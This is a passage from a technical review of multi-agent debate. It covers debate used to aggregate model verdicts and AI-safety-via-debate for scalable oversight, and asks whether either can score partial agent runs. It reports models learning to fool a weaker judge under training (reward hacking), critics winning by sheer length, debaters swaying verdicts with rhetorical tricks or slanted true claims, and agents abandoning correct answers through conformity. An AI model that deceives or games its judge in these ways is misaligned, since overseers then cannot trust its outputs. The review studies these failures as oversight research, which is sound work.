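S is the agent's total weight before the round, and C is the weight added during it. The critique advantage δ is the extra weight that the critique gives the right answer, beyond what the agent's existing belief would have given it. If δ is zero, the belief is a martingale again, and if δ is negative, debate does harm. With S = 10, C = 6 and a constant δ of 0.2, the first round raises the belief in the right answer by 0.0125 and the fifth by 0.005, because the accumulated weight keeps growing. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar material, so their answers become more correlated and the final vote helps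 less. This could explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then decline.

Liu and colleagues then trained models to have a better critique. During training, a model received two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, often with different answers, and earned a reward if its new answer was correct. They compared one round of debate among five agents with the vote just before it, averaged over four sets of competition problems:

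| Model | Change from debate, ordinary training | Change from debate, debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +4.9 |

Without debate training, debate's gain over a vote among the same five agents is close to the zero that Choi and colleagues predict. With training, the gain is clear. But debate takes twice as many answers as that vote, and a larger vote was more accurate than debate for all three models. When the debate-trained Qwen3-8B voted over 32 answers per problem (four on the easiest set), its average accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for debate. The larger vote used more than three times as many answers as debate on most sets, so the comparison doesn't hold the number of answers equal.

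### Weighting by confidence and starting from different answers

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all answers have equal weight. Each agent rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers have more influence. If confident answers are right more often than less confident ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

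If the kettle judges' correct verdicts come with twice the confidence of their wrong ones, they add 2 to the weight instead of 1, and one round raises the expected belief from 0.70 to 0.75. If the wrong verdicts come with twice the confidence, it falls to 0.64. Uniform overconfidence does no harm here, because only the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers matters. When Kaddour and colleagues tested software agents, the models' confidence in finished patches had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Such confidence would do very little to move a debate like this toward the right answer.

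Zhu and colleagues used questions with known answers to train two small models to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to use the confidence of others. They also started each debate by sampling ten answers and keeping five that included as many different answers as possible. With both changes, debate beat a vote of five answers from the models without this training in all 16 comparisons of model and benchmark, by about 2.5 points on average.

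Some of this gain comes from training alone. The same training without the confidence reward gave results 1.3 points lower for Llama and 2.0 points lower for Qwen, and these differences are a better estimate of what confidence contributed than the full gain. Comparing the debate with a vote among independent answers from the trained models would show how much the debate contributed, but the main comparison uses only a vote among answers from the untrained models.

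Starting a debate from different answers needs no training, and this change alone beat the vote in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The debate is still a martingale, but someone is more likely to propose the right answer at the start. The share of Qwen's debates in which this happened rose from 79% to 91%. The method suits questions with many possible answers. When the only verdicts are "success" and "failure", it puts both into the debate even if nine of the ten judges agreed, which discards the most useful information in the sample, how many judges gave each verdict.

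### Debates about verdicts

Most of the experiments above test whether models can answer questions. Hu and colleagues also tested judging. Seven copies of a model either voted once or debated for up to ten rounds. Four of their six benchmarks ask the models to evaluate responses, for example by choosing the better of two, while BIG-Bench and TruthfulQA consist of ordinary questions. Separating the two kinds gives different results:

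| Type of benchmark | Debate better | Equal | Vote better | Average change from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging responses | 10 | 1 | 3 | +1.2 points |
| Answering questions | 5 | 0 | 3 | −1.2 points |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest gain in judging, 4.1 points on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which response followed its instructions. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest loss on questions, 7.8 points on BIG-Bench. Gemini, the strongest model, gained on all six benchmarks. Few of the individual differences are larger than the reported standard errors, mostly 2 to 4 points, but the pattern suggests that debate can help capable judges a little.

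Ten rounds of debate take 70 calls, compared with seven for the vote. Hu and colleagues reduce the number of calls with a rule that stops the debate once the judges' accuracy settles. This happens after two to eight rounds and loses at most about one point of accuracy. As described, the rule tracks how many judges are correct, so an operator would have to set the number of rounds in advance, using cases with known answers.

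*SLMJury* found that debate made judging worse. Three judges gave independent verdicts and then criticized and refined them for up to five rounds, until they agreed or a majority decided. No debate did better than its strongest member alone:

| Debate | Accuracy of debate | Strongest member alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% | −0.69 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% | −0.77 |
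| Best debate between different models | 84.52% | 87.81% | −3.29 |

When the judges are different models, part of the loss from debate may come from the weaker ones, because debate is compared with the strongest judge alone rather than with a vote of all three. The losses for identical models are harder to explain that way, since the copies differed only in temperature. *SLMJury* suggests that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread without anyone finding the error. The judges also had the reference answer from the start, so they had less to work out through debate.

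Choi and colleagues included one judging task, in which models predicted which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The best debate settings beat the vote by 2.0 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama, but their accuracies were only 50.7% and 54.0%, close to chance. The percentages appear to come from a set of 300 questions, for which the standard error would be about 3 points. Picking the best of nine settings also favours debate.

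These results conflict less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues' judges compared responses with more to notice, and their best model was stronger than any in *SLMJury*. In both studies, debate usually made a difference of no more than a few points, as it did when Yu and colleagues used it inside a tree search.

### Equal budgets and mixed models

The case for debate looked stronger when researchers compared it with one quick answer. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five published debate methods against simple baselines, with about six model calls per question. They used four models from 2024 and nine benchmarks. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages on the seven benchmarks without programming are:

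| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer after step-by-step reasoning | 79.0% |
| Majority vote over several such answers | 80.4% |
| Best debate method | 78.2% |
| Other four debate methods | 71.3% to 77.7% |

No debate method significantly beat the single reasoned answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding agents or rounds rarely helped. Voting kept improving with more samples, and debate did not match it at a similar number of tokens.

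The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate because two of the five methods, including the best one in the table, don't ask their agents to reason step by step. Zhang and colleagues found that adding this request improved both. Still, voting is simpler, so debate is worth using only if its results justify the extra computation.

Zhang and colleagues see more promise in mixing models, since models with different training should make different mistakes. For every reply, each agent used either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. With the simplest debate method, the mixture averaged 76.7% accuracy over all nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT alone and 69.9% for Llama alone. Two other methods also did better with the mixture than with either model alone, but a fourth did worse with the mixture than with GPT alone.

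Even so, GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same nine benchmarks with a single reasoned answer. Zhang and colleagues report that mixed debate beats single answers, but they compare it with the average of the two models, which the weaker one lowers to 72.5%. They also don't report a vote among mixed models, which would use the same variety of knowledge without the discussion. Without that comparison, the gain may come from mixing the models and not from the debate.

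The rule for ending a debate also affects the result. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, compared several rules, using three small open models and GPT-5-mini. A debate could end at the first majority or only at unanimity. It could also end when the answers were concentrated enough, as measured by their entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of agents that support answer i. The entropy is 0 when all five agents agree and 0.97 when they split three to two.

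No rule was best in every case. On questions with ten options and seven agents, the entropy rule was best for all three open models. Phi-4-mini, for example, scored 45.0% with it, compared with 43.2% with the first majority and 39.0% with a single answer. On yes-or-no questions about legal contracts, debate did not help the stronger models. GPT-5-mini was right 83.4% of the time alone and at most 80.6% in a debate of three. Reading a long contract and giving a yes-or-no verdict is closer to judging a run than answering a general-knowledge question is.

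Bilgin and colleagues count majority votes only within debates, where each agent has already read what the previous ones wrote. A debate among three copies of Phi-4-mini used 1,393 tokens per general-knowledge question and was right 60.4% of the time, while a single answer used 269 tokens and was right 55.0% of the time. Five separate answers would use about as many tokens as the debate, so the debate would have to be compared with a vote among five such answers before the 5.4-point gain could be credited to discussion.

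They also had GPT-5-mini score the quality of each agent's arguments, which raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the same questions from 60.4% to 67.2%. GPT-5-mini is a much stronger model, so it may have recognized the right answers from its own knowledge. With this scoring, Phi-4-mini reached 64.8% on the contract questions, the same as a single copy working alone.

### Correct minorities and conformity

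A majority can outvote a judge that is right, and a debate can persuade that judge to abandon its answer. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the outvoted side was right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions, debated for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

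He and colleagues attribute these losses to correlated errors, but independent voters would lose correct minorities too. If three independent judges are each right with probability p and there are two possible verdicts, the share of two-to-one splits in which the dissenter is right is:

3p(1 − p)² / [3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p)] = 1 − p

Judges that are 75% accurate would therefore outvote a correct minority in 25% of their splits, even without shared errors or social pressure. He and colleagues count the splits after the debate, so their figure also doesn't show how many dissenters were right at first and then changed their minds.

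He and colleagues also tested two ways of deciding when to overturn the majority. GPT-4o, after reading each debate, made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A small statistical model made 39 correct reversals and nine wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Its inputs included how often the agents endorsed each side's arguments, whether the dissenter held its position, and GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning. They tuned the model's threshold separately on each benchmark, using the same results that they report. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points. The gain is modest, but it suggests that debates contain some evidence that a final vote discards.

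Other experiments show the agents converging more directly. In the panels of Hu and colleagues, the seven judges started with a wide range of verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. After two rounds, they were usually either all right or all wrong. Accuracy changed by about two points or less, so most of this agreement came from judges switching to the view that already had the most support.

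Agents can also change sides without a new argument. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a debate about the feeling of having fun, in which two agents first answered "pleasure" and one answered "laughter". Each side then deferred to the other, so the majority answer changed from "pleasure" to "laughter". One of the agents that switched to "laughter" explained that another agent had chosen it. When Zhang and colleagues compared debates with single quick answers, the methods that corrected the most mistakes also overturned many correct answers. More cautious methods did less of both.

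### From verdicts to the value of a partial run

Tests on ordinary questions tend to overstate how much voting would improve a value function. When a question has ten possible answers, the wrong votes are often spread across several of them, so the right answer can win with 40% of the votes. A verdict on a run has only two options, so all the wrong votes go to the same one and the right one needs a majority. Debate may also work better on a mathematics problem, where one agent can produce a calculation for the others to check, than on an unfinished run that depends on a fact none of the judges has seen. For such a run, the critique advantage δ of Liu and colleagues would be close to zero.

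Tests of judging are closer to the task, but the judges in *SLMJury* had a reference answer, and the judges in Hu and colleagues' study compared finished responses. A judge of a partial run has to forecast what the agent will do next. These forecasts will usually be less accurate, which leaves more errors to correct, but the judges will also have less evidence for correcting them.

A value is also a probability, which a vote on the outcome doesn't estimate. Suppose seven judges all correctly believe that the kettle agent has a 60% chance of success. If they vote on whether it will succeed, all seven vote yes, and the share of votes is 100%. An operator who uses several judges should therefore ask each one for a probability and average the answers, which gives 60% here.

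Correlated errors limit an average just as they limit a vote. If each judge's score has random errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average of K scores is:

σ × √[(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K]

Suppose two sibling pages have true values of 0.5 and 0.3, and σ is 0.2. If the errors on the two pages are independent and normally distributed, a single judge will pick the better page 76% of the time. Five independent judges will pick it 94% of the time, but five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 will pick it only 82% of the time.

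Debate could improve on the average if one judge noticed evidence that the others had missed, since this would reduce an error they all shared. But the convergence that Hu and colleagues observed would harm a tree search. Before a debate, five of seven judges might approve one of the kettle agent's pages and three might approve its sibling, so the first page would rank higher. If each panel then converges on unanimous approval, both pages score 7 out of 7, and the scores no longer give the search a basis for choosing between them.

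## Debate with assigned sides when the judge knows less

Debate can correct an error that every judge shares only if a participant has evidence or ability that the judges lack. The original proposal for AI debate, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), assumed such a gap. It was meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, by having two such systems argue in front of them.

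### Why honesty should win

In the proposed game, two AI debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks a winner. The argument that this rewards honesty has four premises:

1. The judge can't answer the question unaided but can check small, specific claims.
2. A debater that wants to win will attack any false claim it can expose.
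3. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim, and add that only experiments can show where it holds.
4. Training brings both debaters close to their best possible play, so they learn that telling the truth wins.

In one example, Alice argues for a vacation in Alaska and Bob argues for one in Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess this last claim, not everything there is to know about both places. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so the judge can decide from one short line of argument without examining the very large number of other possible ones.

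The same idea works for long calculations. Suppose Alice lies about the result of a computation with 1,000 steps. She must also state the result after 500 steps, and Bob points to the half that contains an error. They then split that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. These are the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one answer without a debate can settle only the problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

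The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won against all nine possible wrong digits on 88.9% of pictures. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one digit at the start.

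### Persuasive falsehoods and disputes too long to check

The first main objection is that a false argument can be more convincing than a true one. Irving and colleagues raise it themselves, noting that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggest using several judges, training them, and relying on debate only for questions that people judge well.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026) tested the objection with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each person read a debate about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty, without having read the story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval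 2.9 to 14.2).

The study kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so a trick picked at random would probably have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep the tricks that work. Only one side used a trick in each debate, so the effects might partly cancel out if both sides did. A debater can also mislead without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are often many ways to win with true claims, so a debater can choose the ones that give the judge a slanted picture.

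The second objection is that an argument may be so long that the honest debater can't find the lie in it. In the 2018 analysis, the honest side might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives new rules under which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The theorem applies to computations that break down into separate steps, so it doesn't help much with an argument that rests on an overall impression.

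### Tests with current models

The best recent evidence for debate with model judges comes from code and logic problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model proposed a solution and a weaker one judged it. With one-sided advice, the strong model only defended its solution. In the debates, a copy of the strong model also acted as critic and was free to agree or disagree. The table shows how many points of macro-F1 the judge gained from the critic.

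| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the three pairs that gained, but not in the other two, where the judges also became less careful. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an operator can easily test both conditions before paying for debates.

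Human judges can gain too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. The model judges in this table had no such belief planted in them:

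| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debaters could give them little new information.

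The human result is also less certain than it looks. Accuracy among people who heard only one side went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so they started ten points higher than the debate group and had less room to improve. After the sessions, the two groups were 9 points apart. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give that difference a standard error of nearly 8 points. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after a debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

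Training the debaters can make a weak judge more reliable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics, using the verdicts of the weaker Flash Lite as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. When the model also learned to criticize its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the true answers. In early experiments, however, the critics learned to win nearly every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long criticism. Limiting criticism to 150 words or fewer solved this problem but left critics less room to explain.

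### One model on both sides

In the web-agent debates of Yu and colleagues, the judge was the same model as the debaters. Two studies from 2026 tested similar arrangements on ordinary questions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, had one model propose an answer, argue against it and then judge. They used two older models:

| Questions | Claude 3.5, alone | Claude 3.5, debate | Pixtral Large, alone | Pixtral Large, debate |
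|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 44.4% | 54.2% | 43.1% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 30.5% | 38.4% | 32.1% | 31.1% |
| Photographs of real scenes | 63.6% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 62.2% |

Claude's gains in science and mathematics are large, but a debate takes several calls and the study doesn't compare it with a vote. Debate didn't help either model read photographs, which is the closest of the three tasks to reading screenshots. This may be because a model often repeats its first mistake when it looks again.

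In *Where Reasoning Diverges*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a debate method that gives copies of a model different perspectives to make them disagree. On questions that need several linked facts, the method scored 10 to 26 points below a single answer for all ten models. On yes-or-no questions, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 39.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because the forced disagreement led it to abandon correct answers.

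Their own method limits the debate to the first point where the copies disagree, and accepts a correction only if it still addresses the question and its quotations appear word for word in the source. On questions where this check rejected at least one correction, accuracy was 56.0% with the check and 48.4% when the system accepted every correction.

### Hidden texts and one-sided advice in 2024

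Debate has succeeded most clearly in an experiment where the judge couldn't see the evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge hadn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

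| What the judge had | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Advice from one side | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | not tested |

When Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with one-sided advice. This supports the central claim of the 2018 debate proposal, at least where debaters can quote a text. Khan and colleagues limit their result to such cases because a dishonest debater could invent another story without verified quotations.

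One-sided advice, which researchers call consultancy, is an easy baseline to beat. The adviser argues for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one the other half. If the judge follows the adviser with probability t regardless of what it argues, the judge's accuracy is:

½ × t + ½ × (1 − t) = ½

A judge that can't tell when the adviser is misleading it therefore does no better than chance, however much the adviser knows. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors human judges made in such sessions arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

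Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how far Khan and colleagues' result carries over. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. In three sets the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, and in the others nothing was hidden. In the main comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater. Debate beat one-sided advice throughout, but the comparison with a judge who simply answered the question was less favourable:

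| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Same comparison, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Adding rounds made no significant difference.

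Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge that always agreed would have been 84% accurate. Under these conditions, debate had no advantage in overall accuracy, and weaker judges were less accurate with it than with one-sided advice. Debate still made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

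### What carries over to scoring a partial run

None of these experiments scored partial runs, so applying their results to agents is an inference. The web-agent debate most resembles the last row of the 2024 table with nothing hidden. In that row, the same model argued and judged, both roles had the same evidence, and accuracy fell. There is little reason to expect debate to produce more than the small gain that Yu and colleagues found.

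An operator could create an information gap by letting the debaters read the whole run while the judge sees only the latest pages. A debater could then quote a line from page 3 of 50 stating that the shop doesn't deliver to islands, and a program could verify the quotation. But in Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model that read the story was right far more often than one that judged a debate about it. A model that has to read the whole run anyway could give the score itself. The arrangement makes more sense when the judge is a person with little time.

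Assigned sides are another difficulty, because one debater must argue that the kettle agent is on the wrong track even when it has a 95% chance of success. In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer so that neither had to lie, and fixed the sides only for experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue better for what they already believe. That favours the truth when the model has read the page correctly, but if it has misread the price, it will argue better for the wrong side.

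An argument should change the score only if it is more common in runs that fail than in runs that succeed, or the reverse. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds of success = old odds × P(argument | success) / P(argument | failure)

A debater can say "the task isn't finished yet" about every unfinished run. The ratio is then 1, and the score shouldn't move.

### A failing test and an undecided agent

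Suppose a coding agent has rewritten a function that reads dates. It runs the tests, sees its new test pass and prepares to submit. A judge that skims the log puts the chance of success at 0.7. The opposing debater finds a line in the middle of the output showing that an older test failed. A program can confirm that the line exists. If debaters can find such a line in 60% of the runs that go on to fail and 20% of those that succeed, the odds of success change from 7:3 to 7:9, and the score drops to 0.44.

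The supporting debater may be able to reply that the same test failed before the agent changed anything. If so, the agent probably didn't break it, and anyone can check this by running the test on the original code. The 2018 argument for debate holds here because each claim is narrow and the judge can verify it. But this exchange requires debaters who can reply to each other, which Yu and colleagues' debaters can't. A single critic with permission to run tests might find both failures with less computation.

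The Matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues measured is different. Its value was about 0.28 just before the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis. At that point, one debater could say that the agent might still find the right file, and the other that it might not. Both would be right, and neither could quote anything in the log to show what the agent would do next. Irving and colleagues similarly note that debating the result of a coin toss isn't useful if the coin is never revealed.

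A debater can also mislead the judge with a story about the future in which each step is plausible but the whole sequence is unlikely. If an agent has an 80% chance of avoiding a serious mistake at each of ten steps, its chance of avoiding one at all ten is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Irving and colleagues had no general solution for random processes like this.

Under the later rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which Holland and colleagues restate, one debater states a probability for the next event, and the other can accept or dispute it. If there is a dispute, the judge draws fresh samples and compares their average with the stated probability. The proof requires a very small margin of error, and by its formula the judge needs roughly 20 to 30 million samples per dispute, even in an easy case.

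A rougher check takes much less computation. If one debater puts the Matplotlib agent's chance of success at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, and one of them is right, the majority result of nine continuations will identify the correct debater about 90% of the time. The continuations provide the evidence, and the debate only helps decide which scores are worth checking. Checking only disputed scores could save a lot of computation if there were few of them. The check works only where the operator can restore the agent's state, which is possible for a code repository but usually not for a live shop.
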